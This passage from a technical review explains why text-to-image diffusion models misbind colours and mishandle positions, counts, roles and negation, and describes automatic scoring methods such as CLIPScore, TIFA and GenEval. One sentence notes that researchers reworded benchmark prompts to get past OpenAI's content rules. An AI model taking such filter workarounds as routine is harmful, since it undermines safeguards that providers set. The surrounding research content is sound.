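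Their method for correcting colours, also called Magnet, tests the object words more directly. To make a banana blue, it measures how adding "blue" shifts the embeddings of five similar objects and adds the average shift to the embedding of "banana". It then subtracts the corresponding shifts for the other colours in the prompt, leaving the padding unchanged. On 240 prompts with two coloured objects, human annotators found the right colour on 74% of the objects that appeared, compared with 59% for plain Stable Diffusion. Reversing the sign of the shifts swapped the two objects' colours, which is good evidence that the embedding of the object word helps determine which object gets which colour.

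#### Two warning signs in CLIP

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, looked for signs in CLIP that a property or an object will go missing or end up in the wrong place. One sign is entropy, which is high when an embedding spreads its content evenly over its entries instead of concentrating it in a few. For token i, whose embedding has d entries c(i, 1) to c(i, d), they compute:

p(i, j) = |c(i, j)| / Σₖ |c(i, k)|

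H(i) = −(1/log d) · Σⱼ p(i, j) log p(i, j)

The entropy H is 1 if all entries are equally large and 0 if only one of them differs from zero. Objects and colours that come later in a prompt have higher entropy and fail more often. In 220 pictures that contained both requested objects, the second colour was missing or wrong substantially more often than the first. The same noun has higher entropy when it comes later, so the choice of words doesn't explain the difference in entropy. The average increase was only 0.0033, but it was very consistent.

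Embeddings with high entropy also tend to point closer to the direction that CLIP's embeddings have in common. When Hong and colleagues rotated embeddings towards this direction, the share of lost objects and attributes rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away by the same amount lowered it to 22.3%, and random rotations of equal size had almost no effect. Embeddings close to this shared direction are presumably less distinctive, so they give the image network a weaker signal.

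The other sign is attention in CLIP's first layer. Hiding a colour word from attention in that layer raised the rate of loss by 58.5 percentage points, compared with only 1.0 point when the word was hidden in a middle layer. By the middle layer, the other tokens probably already carry the colour information. This agrees with Magnet's finding that the colour word's own embedding is often not enough to colour the object.

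It is less clear that the first layer determines which object gets the colour, since the experiment measured lost colours, not swapped ones. Hong and colleagues therefore checked whether a colour has a stronger attention link to its own object than to the other one. Correct pairs had the stronger link in about 98% of comparisons with wrong pairs, but most of this effect came from word position, because a colour is usually next to its own object in the sentence. When the researchers controlled for distance, the figure fell to between 62% and 66%, where chance is 50%.

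### Attention in the image network

Feng and colleagues found faults in both the encoder and the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a case study, they generated a picture from "a red apple". They generated a second picture from the same starting noise, but replaced the token embeddings with those of the same words in "a green bag and a red apple". The second picture had a large green region although "green" was not among the tokens, so the embeddings of the other words must have contained information about the colour.

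The other half of the case study looks at a picture of a bird and a bear. The attention map for "bird" was bright where the bird stood, but also around the bear's mouth, and the bear ended up with something like a beak. This looks like a fault of the image network, which applied the word "bird" to part of the bear. But this is only one picture, and the map shows only that the misplaced attention and the beak occurred together.

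Feng and colleagues argue that faulty attention maps contribute little to leaked colours. Their method encodes each noun phrase separately while leaving the maps almost unchanged, so each image patch attends to the same words but receives information from them that is less mixed with the rest of the prompt. For a prompt about a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles, the map for "yellow" still partly covered the tiles, but the tiles were no longer yellow.

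Encoding phrases separately corrected few colour errors on CC-500, a set of simple prompts that each ask for two objects in different colours. Stable Diffusion drew both objects in 34.5% of its pictures and gave both the right colour in 19.2%. With separate encoding, the figures were 38.0% and 22.7%. Among pictures with both objects, the share with the right colours therefore rose only from 56% to 60%. This suggests that cleaner content is not enough to correct most errors, but the method may have removed only part of the contamination, because it keeps the original padding and averages the separate phrases with the original prompt.

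Trusca and colleagues instead changed the attention maps, confining each attribute's attention to the regions that attend to its object. When they applied this method to DeepFloyd IF without changing its T5 encoder, the rate at which human raters saw a colour leak on CC-500 fell from 73.0% to 60.6%. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives a drop of only 2.5 points.) They also tested SynGen, an earlier method that makes each attribute's map more like its object's and less like those of other words. Its leakage rate was 32.1%, about half the 64.9% of plain Stable Diffusion. These results indicate that the maps contribute to leakage, even if they are not the only cause.

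#### Missing objects and misplaced colours

*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) connects misplaced colours to object neglect. Stable Diffusion does not ensure that any patch attends strongly to a particular token. If no patch attends strongly to "cat" in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the picture has no cat. The embedding of "cat" also contains information from "blue", so neglecting "cat" removes one of the ways "blue" can affect the picture. By this reasoning, strengthening attention to neglected objects, as the paper's method does, should also improve the colours.

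Getting both objects into the picture is necessary for correct colours, but it doesn't stop a colour from landing on the wrong object. Attend-and-Excite improves colour accuracy only to a limited extent. In the ratings that Zhuang and colleagues collected, it raised the share of requested objects that appeared from 66% to 85%, while the share of those objects with the right colour rose from 59% to 66%. Trusca and colleagues found no reduction in leakage (65.4%, compared with 64.9% for plain Stable Diffusion).

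#### Early steps and large areas

Colours seem to settle early in denoising. When Zarei and colleagues used their improved embeddings only during the noisiest fifth of the process, the colour score was close to the one they got from using them throughout. At that stage, little is recognisable beyond large areas.

Clark and Jaini often saw Imagen match a colour to the wrong object. Given a picture of a small yellow sphere and a larger grey object, the model favoured the caption "a gray sphere". They suggest that when a picture is mostly noise, knowing the colour of a large area helps the network reduce its error, even if the caption attaches that colour to the wrong shape. If so, the training objective sometimes rewards the wrong pairing. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why Imagen had a perfect score when the caption gave both colours and scored 73% when it gave only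 one. It would also apply to any text encoder, since Imagen uses T5.

The size of the image network also matters. In tests by Zarei and colleagues, DeepFloyd IF scored 0.60 for colour, and a version with the same encoder but a smaller first-stage network scored 0.44.

### Habits from the training data

A model can fail simply because it has rarely seen what the prompt describes. *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) gives the examples "a blue pizza" and "a glass cat", which may come out in the wrong colour or material even if the model reliably draws a red car. In an example from Trusca and colleagues, all the models could draw "yellow grass and silver fence", but only those with their corrections could draw "silver grass and yellow fence". The two prompts have the same words and structure, so an encoder that merely mixed up the colours should do about equally badly on both.

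Such habits can be mistaken for a fault in the encoder. Feng and colleagues report that "a yellow apple and red bananas" tends to produce yellow bananas, and they attribute this to "yellow" entering the embedding of "bananas". But bananas are usually yellow, so a model that ignored the colours in the prompt would also draw yellow bananas. Their experiment with the green bag is more convincing, because an apple in the original prompt was not the same solid green.

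CLIP's embeddings also reflect associations between objects and their usual colours. Zhuang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 60 objects with and without seven common colours. Every colour changed the embedding of a chair by a similar amount, but for objects with a characteristic colour, such as bananas, the change depended heavily on whether the colour was the usual one. The training data can therefore distort the result through both the encoder and the image network.

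#### Experiments with controlled data

Training a model on data that researchers control is a better test of whether the data causes these failures than trying unusual prompts, which may be hard for other reasons. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) notes that captions often leave out the obvious. If people write "strawberry" under pictures of red strawberries, a model may never learn to separate the fruit from its colour. In one example, a prompt for a yellow strawberry produced a red one. The researchers then trained models with part of the description masked in a chosen share of the prompts. The larger the share, the more slowly the models learned each concept, and the more trouble they had with combinations outside the training data. Vague captions are thus a cause of the problem, at least in small models.

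Rarity has a similar effect. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), models learned to draw simple shapes in different colours and sizes. They learned under-represented colours much later in training when the requested combination differed from the training examples in more properties, such as a small blue triangle, which differed in two. Such a model can look competent on familiar combinations long before it can draw unfamiliar ones.

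Whether more training data helps depends partly on which combinations it shows. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on only some of the possible combinations of two properties and tested them on the rest. With the total number of pictures fixed, covering more combinations helped more than including more pictures of each one. This suggests that a modest number of pictures of fruits in unusual colours would help a model draw a yellow strawberry more than another million pictures of red strawberries would.

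Evidence from real training data is weaker. *ConceptMix* (2024) examined 1,000 random captions from LAION, the collection of internet images used to train Stable Diffusion, and kept the 882 that mentioned an object. Of these, 476 mentioned a colour but only 24 mentioned a shape. The scarcity of shape words fits the lower scores that most models get for shape, though shapes may also be harder to draw. Scarcity doesn't explain swapped colours, because colour was the most common property in the sample. Learned associations between objects and their usual colours can't explain Clark and Jaini's results either, since a sphere has no usual colour.

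### Models with newer text encoders

If CLIP were the main cause, models with other encoders should be clearly better at binding properties to the right objects. Zarei and colleagues used BLIP-VQA to score several models on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects and properties.

| Model | Text encoder | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
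| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| FLUX.1 | T5, with a pooled CLIP embedding | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

PixArt-α, which uses only T5, did worse than SDXL with its two CLIP encoders. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 got much better colour scores, but they also differ from the older models in their image networks and training data, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from T5. Clark and Jaini note that Imagen became worse at specific colours and positions when its developers replaced T5 with CLIP, which is some evidence that T5 helped.

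Repairs to CLIP's embeddings have much less effect on newer models. Hong and colleagues' method raised SDXL's colour score from 0.59 to 0.70, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's only from 0.78 to 0.79. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also receives the prompt through T5, so it probably depends less on CLIP. In the same tests, it still struggled with complex prompts, which combine several objects and properties. It scored 0.50 on these against SDXL's 0.44, a much smaller lead than its 0.19 on colour.

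*ORCA* (2026) offers an explanation for errors that persist with T5. A text encoder preserves which property belongs to which object, but in a form shaped by language rather than pictures, and the ordinary denoising objective doesn't directly reward the image network for connecting the two. Adding a term to the training loss that does reward this improved GenEval results in three types of diffusion model, with the largest gains on attribute binding, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. The explanation also fits the success of the linear map, which made existing information in CLIP's output easier to use. But the models were small, and one scored only 0.291 out of 1 on GenEval even with the added term, so the gain may not carry over to large systems.

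Full language models seem to represent the pairing better still. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion with Sana, whose text encoder is Google's language model Gemma. Adding instructions about placement to the prompt tended to help Sana more, while stronger guidance and a loss that assigns objects to regions tended to help Stable Diffusion more. The researchers think Gemma can readily represent both the placement and the properties of each object, whereas CLIP, Stable Diffusion's encoder, can't. They inferred this from which repairs worked, without measuring the encoders directly.

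The claim that the encoder loses the pairing is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for current models. The other two don't depend on CLIP. Joint attention still gives every token some weight in every patch, and a better encoder doesn't add unusual pairings, such as glass cats, to the training pictures. Their relative importance in current models is hard to judge, because most of the detailed experiments are old. The exchange of padding embeddings and the case study with the apple and the bear used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the link between neglect and misbinding also comes from early Stable Diffusion. The measurements of entropy and first-layer attention apply only to CLIP. The evidence that changing attention maps reduces leakage extends to DeepFloyd IF, but that model still uses cross-attention.

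Something like the padding problem could recur in newer systems. If Qwen-Image's five template tokens had to represent both a black dog and a brown cat, they might mix the colours as CLIP's padding does.

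## Why are positions, actions, counts and negations harder than colours?

A single patch of a picture can show that a cat is brown, but it cannot show that the cat is to the left of a dog, that it is chasing the dog, or that there are four cats. Checking that a street has no cars means looking at the whole street. Attention therefore suits colours better, because it can pass "brown" to a patch of fur, which then becomes brown, whereas the network has to turn words like "left of" or "four" into an arrangement of many patches.

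These instructions also depend on how the words fit together. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" differ only in word order but describe different scenes. In "a street with no cars", "no" has to reverse the usual effect of "cars". Matching two colours to two objects also depends on word order, which is partly why models fail at it more often than at drawing a single colour.

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* draws a logical distinction between conditions on one object and conditions on two, which are notably harder for models to satisfy. In "a blue cube on a red sphere", "blue" applies only to the cube, whereas "on" relates the cube to the sphere. In human judgements collected by Hayes and colleagues, FLUX.1 followed 93% of the colour prompts, 50% of the position prompts and only 7% of those that reversed a normal relation. The other four models followed between 10% and 23% of the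 position prompts. Newer text encoders haven't removed such errors. In examples from *CCG Diffusion*, Sana put a chicken on top of a suitcase instead of to its right, and drew four rabbits instead of two, some of them merged with refrigerators.

### Early tests of relations

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) had people judge how well OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew simple relations. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they wrote five prompts by randomly combining everyday objects and characters, for example "a box on a knife". They took the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in total, and 169 participants selected the ones that matched the prompt.

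On average, participants accepted 22% of the pictures, including 17% of those showing physical relations and 28% of those showing relations involving an agent. Conwell and Ullman suggest that part of this difference may come from generous interpretation, since one robot touching another could pass for one robot helping another. No relation scored significantly above 50%.

Acceptance varied widely around the averages, even among prompts with the same relation. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could also draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. The successes may therefore depend more on how common a combination is in the training pictures than on a general ability to draw "touching" or "in".

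Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated the test on DALL-E 3, rewording 25 of the prompts, in some cases to get past OpenAI's content rules. Agreement rose for every relation, and for "in", "on" and "near" it went from below 40% to above 80%. They then wrote 60 prompts with three objects and two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Agreement was low for most combinations. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that gets each relation right 60% of the time would get both right only 36% of the time.

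### How a small model learns positions

Outsiders can't retrain DALL-E 3 or look inside it, so these tests don't show how a model turns "above" into a position. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on a task simple enough to trace. Their 10,000 pictures were 128 by 128 pixels, and each showed two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. Captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle" used eight spatial relations (left, right, above, below and the four diagonals). In a small share of the pictures, the shapes overlapped and the captions used phrases such as "in front of".

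Text reached the image tokens only through cross-attention. The researchers compared several text encoders, including T5 and a crude substitute that gave each token a fixed random vector, tested both with and without a code for the token's position in the sentence. The random vectors contain no knowledge of language, so the image network has to learn what every word means.

With either T5 or the random vectors with word order, the model learned colours first, then shapes, then which shape had which colour, and finally positions. T5 sped up learning and shortened the gaps between these stages. The table gives the scores of the largest models after training. The last column is for prompts with "the" inserted before the second object.

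| Text encoder | Right shapes | Right colour on each shape | Right relation | Right relation with "the" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, with word order | 88% | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| Random vectors, without word order | 86% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 86% | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 81% | 77% | 76% | 78% |

The scores without word order are about what guessing would give. Cross-attention adds up contributions from all the tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without word order, "red", "square", "above", "blue" and "circle" could describe four scenes, because either shape could be red and either could be on top. A model that drew the right shapes 86% of the time and guessed among the four scenes would be right about 21% of the time.

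#### Two attention heads

In the model that used random vectors with word order, Wang and colleagues found two attention heads that do most of the work.

The first head, in an early layer, compares each image token's position in the grid with the relation word. For "above", its attention scores rise smoothly towards the top of the picture, so tokens near the top receive the most information from the word. This marks the area where the first object should go. The head is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise. For "below and to the right", its attention map is roughly the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

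The second head, in a later layer, connects the marked areas with the shape words. Tokens in one area attend to "square" and those in the other to "circle", and the head passes on the information needed to draw each shape. It is most active between steps 4 and 8 of the 14.

Blocking the first head's attention to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while blocking other heads made almost no difference. (The intact model scored lower here than in the table.) The remaining 33% is still above the 12.5% expected from random placement among eight relations, so other parts of the network probably convey some of the relation too. Blocking the second head's attention to the object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. To check that the heads work in sequence, the researchers gave the second head only the position codes and the first head's output. Tokens in the marked area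 then attended to "square", but without the first head's output there was no clear pattern.

#### Why one extra word misplaces the objects

In the model with T5, the image network instead learned to read both the shape and the relation from the second shape word. In "red triangle is above blue circle", T5's embedding of "circle" already reflects "above". Blocking attention to the relation word barely affected the model, whereas blocking the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour binding and relations by 50%.

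The researchers confirmed this by editing the embedding. They calculated the average effect of each relation on the second shape word, subtracted the effect of "lower left" and added three times the effect of "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

This makes the model brittle because anything that changes the embedding of "circle" can also change the position. Inserting "the" shifted the embedding partly along directions that the image network treats as spatial relations. On average, the first object moved about 33 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width, to the left relative to the second. Relation accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, though the colours stayed on the right shapes. Adding "the" can't alter a random vector for "circle", because that vector is the same in every sentence.

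The test was harsh because the training captions never had "the" in front of an object. A model trained on ordinary captions would see such phrases constantly and could learn to ignore the effect of the extra word. The model with CLIP also gets the relation mainly from the object's token, yet it still worked with the extra word, so relying on that token doesn't have to make a model brittle.

Evidence from a pretrained model is limited. PixArt-Sigma, which has a similar design, placed objects poorly, with more than trivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 object pairs. The researchers examined its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", by blocking one token at a time. Most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. They consider this consistent with their small models, but the small model with T5 had hardly needed the relation word. They also found three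 heads whose weights suggest a role in placing objects. The experiment supports the idea that a few heads handle position, but not the more specific claim that the model reads the relation from the object's token. Newer models with joint attention could work differently.

### Counting

Small counts are much easier than large ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, checked pictures from GPT-4o by hand and found that the model always drew the correct number when asked for one to three objects. Its accuracy was 92.5% for four objects, 71% for five and 12.5% for ten.

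Researchers trace much of the difficulty with counting to the starting noise. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 artificial pictures with exact counts, then paired 100 samples of noise with 3,000 counting prompts. Pictures made from the same noise sample tended to have objects in the same places, and often a particular number of them, whatever the prompt asked for. The researchers then built the requested number into the noise by drawing that many boxes and scaling down the noise inside them. After training with such noise, the model produced the exact count in 85.3% of pictures with 1 to 50 objects, compared with 20.0% after training with ordinary noise. Describing every object separately in the prompt raised accuracy only to 25.8%.

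With ordinary noise, accuracy stayed below 23% whether the training set had 1,000 or 500,000 pictures, and larger models did not do consistently better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit is inherent to diffusion models. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they made only small adjustments to existing models and did not train any from scratch.

#### What large numbers do

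Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five open models without retraining them. They kept the object and the starting noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. People who did not know the requested number counted the objects in 3,088 pictures. The table's middle columns give the share of picture pairs in which the larger request produced more objects, leaving out pairs with equal counts. If the number in the prompt had no effect, a model would score about 50%.

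| Model | More objects when asked for more (2 to 8) | More objects when asked for more (12 to 25) | Exact count (12 to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

All five models followed the requested number of objects when it was small. Above ten, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still followed it loosely, while FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did not follow it reliably. The results cover only 16 types of object, so small differences between models mean little.

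In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a large number in the prompt kept the layout but changed the number of objects drawn, which fell about as often as it rose. Replacing only the fine detail of the noise, while keeping the prompt and the noise's coarse structure, changed the count about two-thirds as much as a new number did. The noise therefore fixes the composition of a large group but not the exact number of objects in it. Zhao and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because they had fine-tuned their model, which they say makes it depend more on the noise.

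The text encoder keeps information about large numbers. A simple statistical model could put large numbers in the right order 89% of the time from the pooled CLIP embedding. The number word also affects the picture. When Yue and Vance swapped one large number for another during the first few denoising steps, the count changed in 64% of cases, but only 46% of those changes were in the right direction.

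The model can often draw the right number of objects in a large group if it starts from a layout showing that number. The researchers cut an object out of one of the model's own pictures, arranged copies in a grid and added noise until the grid was barely visible. Starting from this noisy grid, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the right number in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. If the prompt gave a different number, the model usually kept the number in the grid. If the prompt named a different object of similar shape, the model repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of pictures. The comparison slightly favours the grid, because the model received it at about the point when number words stop having much effect.

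Nobody has established why large number words have no consistent effect. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) offers one possible explanation. Inside a FLUX.1 model, it found a pattern of activity that grows with the number of objects, but a prompt for five apples also activated the patterns for neighbouring numbers. The model seems to represent "more" and "fewer" well but exact values poorly. Training data may also contain too few examples, since Zhao and colleagues note that photographs mostly show one to five objects. However, when Yue and Vance fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,653 correctly counted pictures of large groups, people who counted the objects in its output found no reliable improvement for numbers above twelve.

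### Reversed roles

In a picture of "a mouse chasing a cat", the mouse has to be behind the cat, face it and look like a pursuer, and the cat has to look as if it is fleeing. The roles therefore affect the pose and gaze of both animals as well as their positions.

Fu and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 on 30 prompts and their reversals, such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit" and "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Reversal hardly affected "near" and "touching", which mean the same in both directions, but it clearly reduced agreement for "on", "in" and "chasing". As a rough test of whether this happens because reversed scenes are rare in the training data, the researchers used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence. The correlation with agreement was only 0.09, so either rarity explains little or this is a poor measure of it.

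Rarity alone doesn't explain why models get some actions wrong. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) found that models fail on "mouse chasing cat" but can draw "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare. They suggest that the problem is how common the scene is with the roles reversed. The training data presumably contain many cats chasing mice but few boys chasing mice, so only "mouse chasing cat" competes with a common reversed scene.

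They tested ten actions on five models, including SDXL and DALL-E 3. A vision-language model scored how well each picture matched its prompt and the reversed prompt. When the prompt gave the unusual direction of an action, every model's pictures matched the reversed prompt better. SDXL's pictures scored 57 out of 100 against the actual prompt and 80 against the reversed one, and DALL-E 3's scored 69 and 85.

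To test their explanation, Malakouti and Kovashka fine-tuned SDXL on scenes that contain one of the unusual roles without the familiar competitor. For "mouse chasing cat", these included a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. The gap in favour of the reversed prompt shrank from 23 points to 8, almost entirely because the reversed prompt's score fell. The model therefore drew the familiar scene less often, but by this measure it hardly got better at drawing the requested one, whose score rose by only about one point. However, human raters preferred the fine-tuned model to plain SDXL in 69% of comparisons, though they saw only its three highest-scoring pictures.

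Earlier results suggest that a scene's familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), DALL-E 3 correctly drew "a dog chasing a cat" in 21 of 30 attempts but did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog", even though that scene is also plausible. In the same paper, 12 of SDXL's failed pictures of a mouse chasing a cat were missing an animal, 7 had the wrong direction and only 2 reversed the roles. After the model was fine-tuned on a balanced set of mice chasing cats and cats chasing mice, 4 pictures were missing an animal and 6 reversed the roles. A model has to draw both animals before it can mix up their roles, so reducing object neglect can make role errors more visible.

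These experiments concern what the models learned from their data. They don't identify the part of the network that assigns the roles, whereas the two heads that place a square above a circle have been identified.

### Negation

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested negation in *NegT2IBench* by comparing matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". They generated 211,200 pictures with 11 model configurations and scored them with object detectors and similar programs. A picture had to contain every object named in the prompt, so a model couldn't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup.

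With one statement per prompt, colour accuracy was 85.0% for ordinary prompts and 31.3% for negated ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points for materials and 15 for directions such as "left of", and hardly changed for "near" and "far from", going from 45.8% to 43.2%. Models were less accurate on "above" to begin with, and a picture can satisfy "not above" by chance in many ways, so the smaller drops don't show that models handle "not above" well.

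The result for colour is striking because most cups aren't red, so a model that ignored "non-red" should usually pass. Missing or extra cups can't explain most of the failures, since the ordinary prompts failed for any reason only 15% of the time. So mentioning red must often make the cup red. Across the whole benchmark, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out in 41.5% of failed statements. A control prompt that asks only for "a cup" would allow a direct measurement of the effect of the word "red", but Elfatairy and colleagues leave that for future work.

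Models get the colour of a cup wrong when the prompt negates it, even though that colour is visible in one part of the picture. The need to consider the whole scene therefore can't fully explain the problem.

No experiment has yet established why models mishandle negation. One plausible cause is that softmax attention weights are never negative, so "non" can reduce the attention that the cup's patches give to "red" but can't make them subtract "red". The negation has to work by changing the embedding of "red" or through later calculations in the network. Ordinary captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so they contain few examples from which a model could learn to do this.

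The text encoder may also contribute to failures on negation, since CLIP scores near chance on negated captions. Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to represent negation better, but overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. This is weak evidence that a better encoder doesn't help much, because the model is old and the two runs used different guidance strengths. Results from newer models also suggest this. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 klein use language models as encoders, which should represent "non-red" much better than CLIP does, yet their accuracy on single statements fell from 67.5% to 35.2% and from 72.8% to 29.0% when the statements were negated. The image network probably uses the negation poorly even when the encoder represents it. Janus-Pro-7B, which generates image tokens in sequence, scored about 55% with and without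 negation, though its accuracy on ordinary prompts was among the lowest.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), whose tests included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also finds that the common error is drawing the unwanted thing anyway. Where a model accepts a negative prompt, users can partly avoid the problem by putting "hat" there instead of writing "no hat", so the model doesn't have to interpret "no". However, *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* notes that a hat may still appear.

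## How can a program score whether a picture matches its text?

Suppose an image model receives the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" and draws five white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. Six of the prompt's seven atoms are right. Depending on the method, the picture could score 0.86, 0.81, 0.73 or 0, even if all the methods start from the same observations.

Automatic scoring needs a second model, called the judge model, to examine the picture. Methods differ in which judge model they use, what it checks, and how they combine its results into one score.

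### Comparing embeddings

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to grade captions that software had written for photographs. At the time, researchers mostly graded such captions by comparing them with several written by people. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the text, so other researchers could also use it to grade a picture made from a prompt.

CLIP turns the picture into an embedding v, and the text, with the words "A photo depicts" in front, into an embedding c. The score is:

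CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

Cosine similarity can in theory range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value, and their values mostly ran from about 0 to 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches this range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.32 becomes a score of 0.80, but that doesn't mean the picture shows 80% of the prompt.

CLIPScore works with any text short enough for CLIP, and it is fast. One consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 picture-text pairs a minute. It is also fairly good at detecting a wrong object. When one noun in a true caption was changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle", the true caption scored higher than the altered one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

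CLIP is much worse at capturing how the words fit together. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words" and confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". This agrees with Clark and Jaini's finding that CLIP recognises colours but assigns them to objects hardly better than chance. CLIP is also poor at counting, so a fifth bicycle might barely change the score. Even if the score did drop, it wouldn't show that the number of bicycles was the cause.

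Whether a CLIPScore is good depends on the kind of picture. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a score of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

### Questions written by a language model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, took an idea from research on automatic summaries. A program can test a summary by writing questions about it and checking that the original text gives the same answers. TIFA treats the prompt as a summary of the picture, so any question that the prompt answers should have the same answer in the picture. It works in three stages:

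1. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, following 15 worked examples. For "three" in "A photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of answers for each.
2. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The program drops a question if these answers don't agree well enough with GPT-3's. Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the remaining questions by hand and found only 7 that were unreasonable.
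3. A judge that can answer questions about pictures receives the picture and the remaining questions.

The score is the share of the N questions that the judge answers as expected:

TIFA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[judge's answer to question i = expected answer i]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Hu and colleagues also published a fixed set of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions, an average of 6.3 per prompt, so that studies can compare their results.

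TIFA works with ordinary prompts and shows what went wrong. If it asked two questions about each of the seven atoms, and the judge counted correctly, the picture with five bicycles would score 12 out of 14, or 0.86. But the score depends on the list of questions. If the filter had dropped one of the two questions about the number of bicycles, the same picture would score 12 out of 13, or 0.92.

Cho and colleagues found that TIFA's questions often overlap. For "A chair in the corner on a boat", one question was "is this a boat?" and another was "what type of vehicle is this?" Asking twice about every element would do no harm, but the filter removes some questions and keeps others, so a missing boat can lower the score more than a missing chair. A single question can also cover too much. If the judge answers "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?", the motorcycle may be missing or may be the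 wrong color.

### Measuring with an object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector to score pictures. An object detector is a network that finds objects in a picture, names them, and draws a box around each. The benchmark has 553 prompts in six categories, made by filling in templates with 80 types of everyday object, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and four positions.

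| Category | Prompts | Prompt of this kind | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | The object is present |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bird and a skateboard | Both objects are present |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | The detector finds exactly four |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | The object has the colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a cat | The boxes are in the right places |
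| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a black dog and a brown cat | Each object has its own colour |

The detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the program normally ignores objects that score 0.3 or lower. For counting, the program raises the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to report extra objects with low confidence when there are several of the same kind.

To check a position, the program compares the centres of the boxes. Object B counts as being to the right of object A if:

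x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)

Here x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is the box's width. If the cat's box is 200 pixels wide and the dog's is 300, the dog's centre must be more than 50 pixels further right. Without this margin, two nearly merged animals would count as side by side if their centres differed by a single pixel.

To check an object's colour, the program crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey, and uses CLIP to pick the colour that fits best. This leaves only one object in view, so CLIP doesn't have to match colours to objects. Without the cropping and the grey background, the colour checks on two-object prompts agreed with human judgements hardly better than chance.

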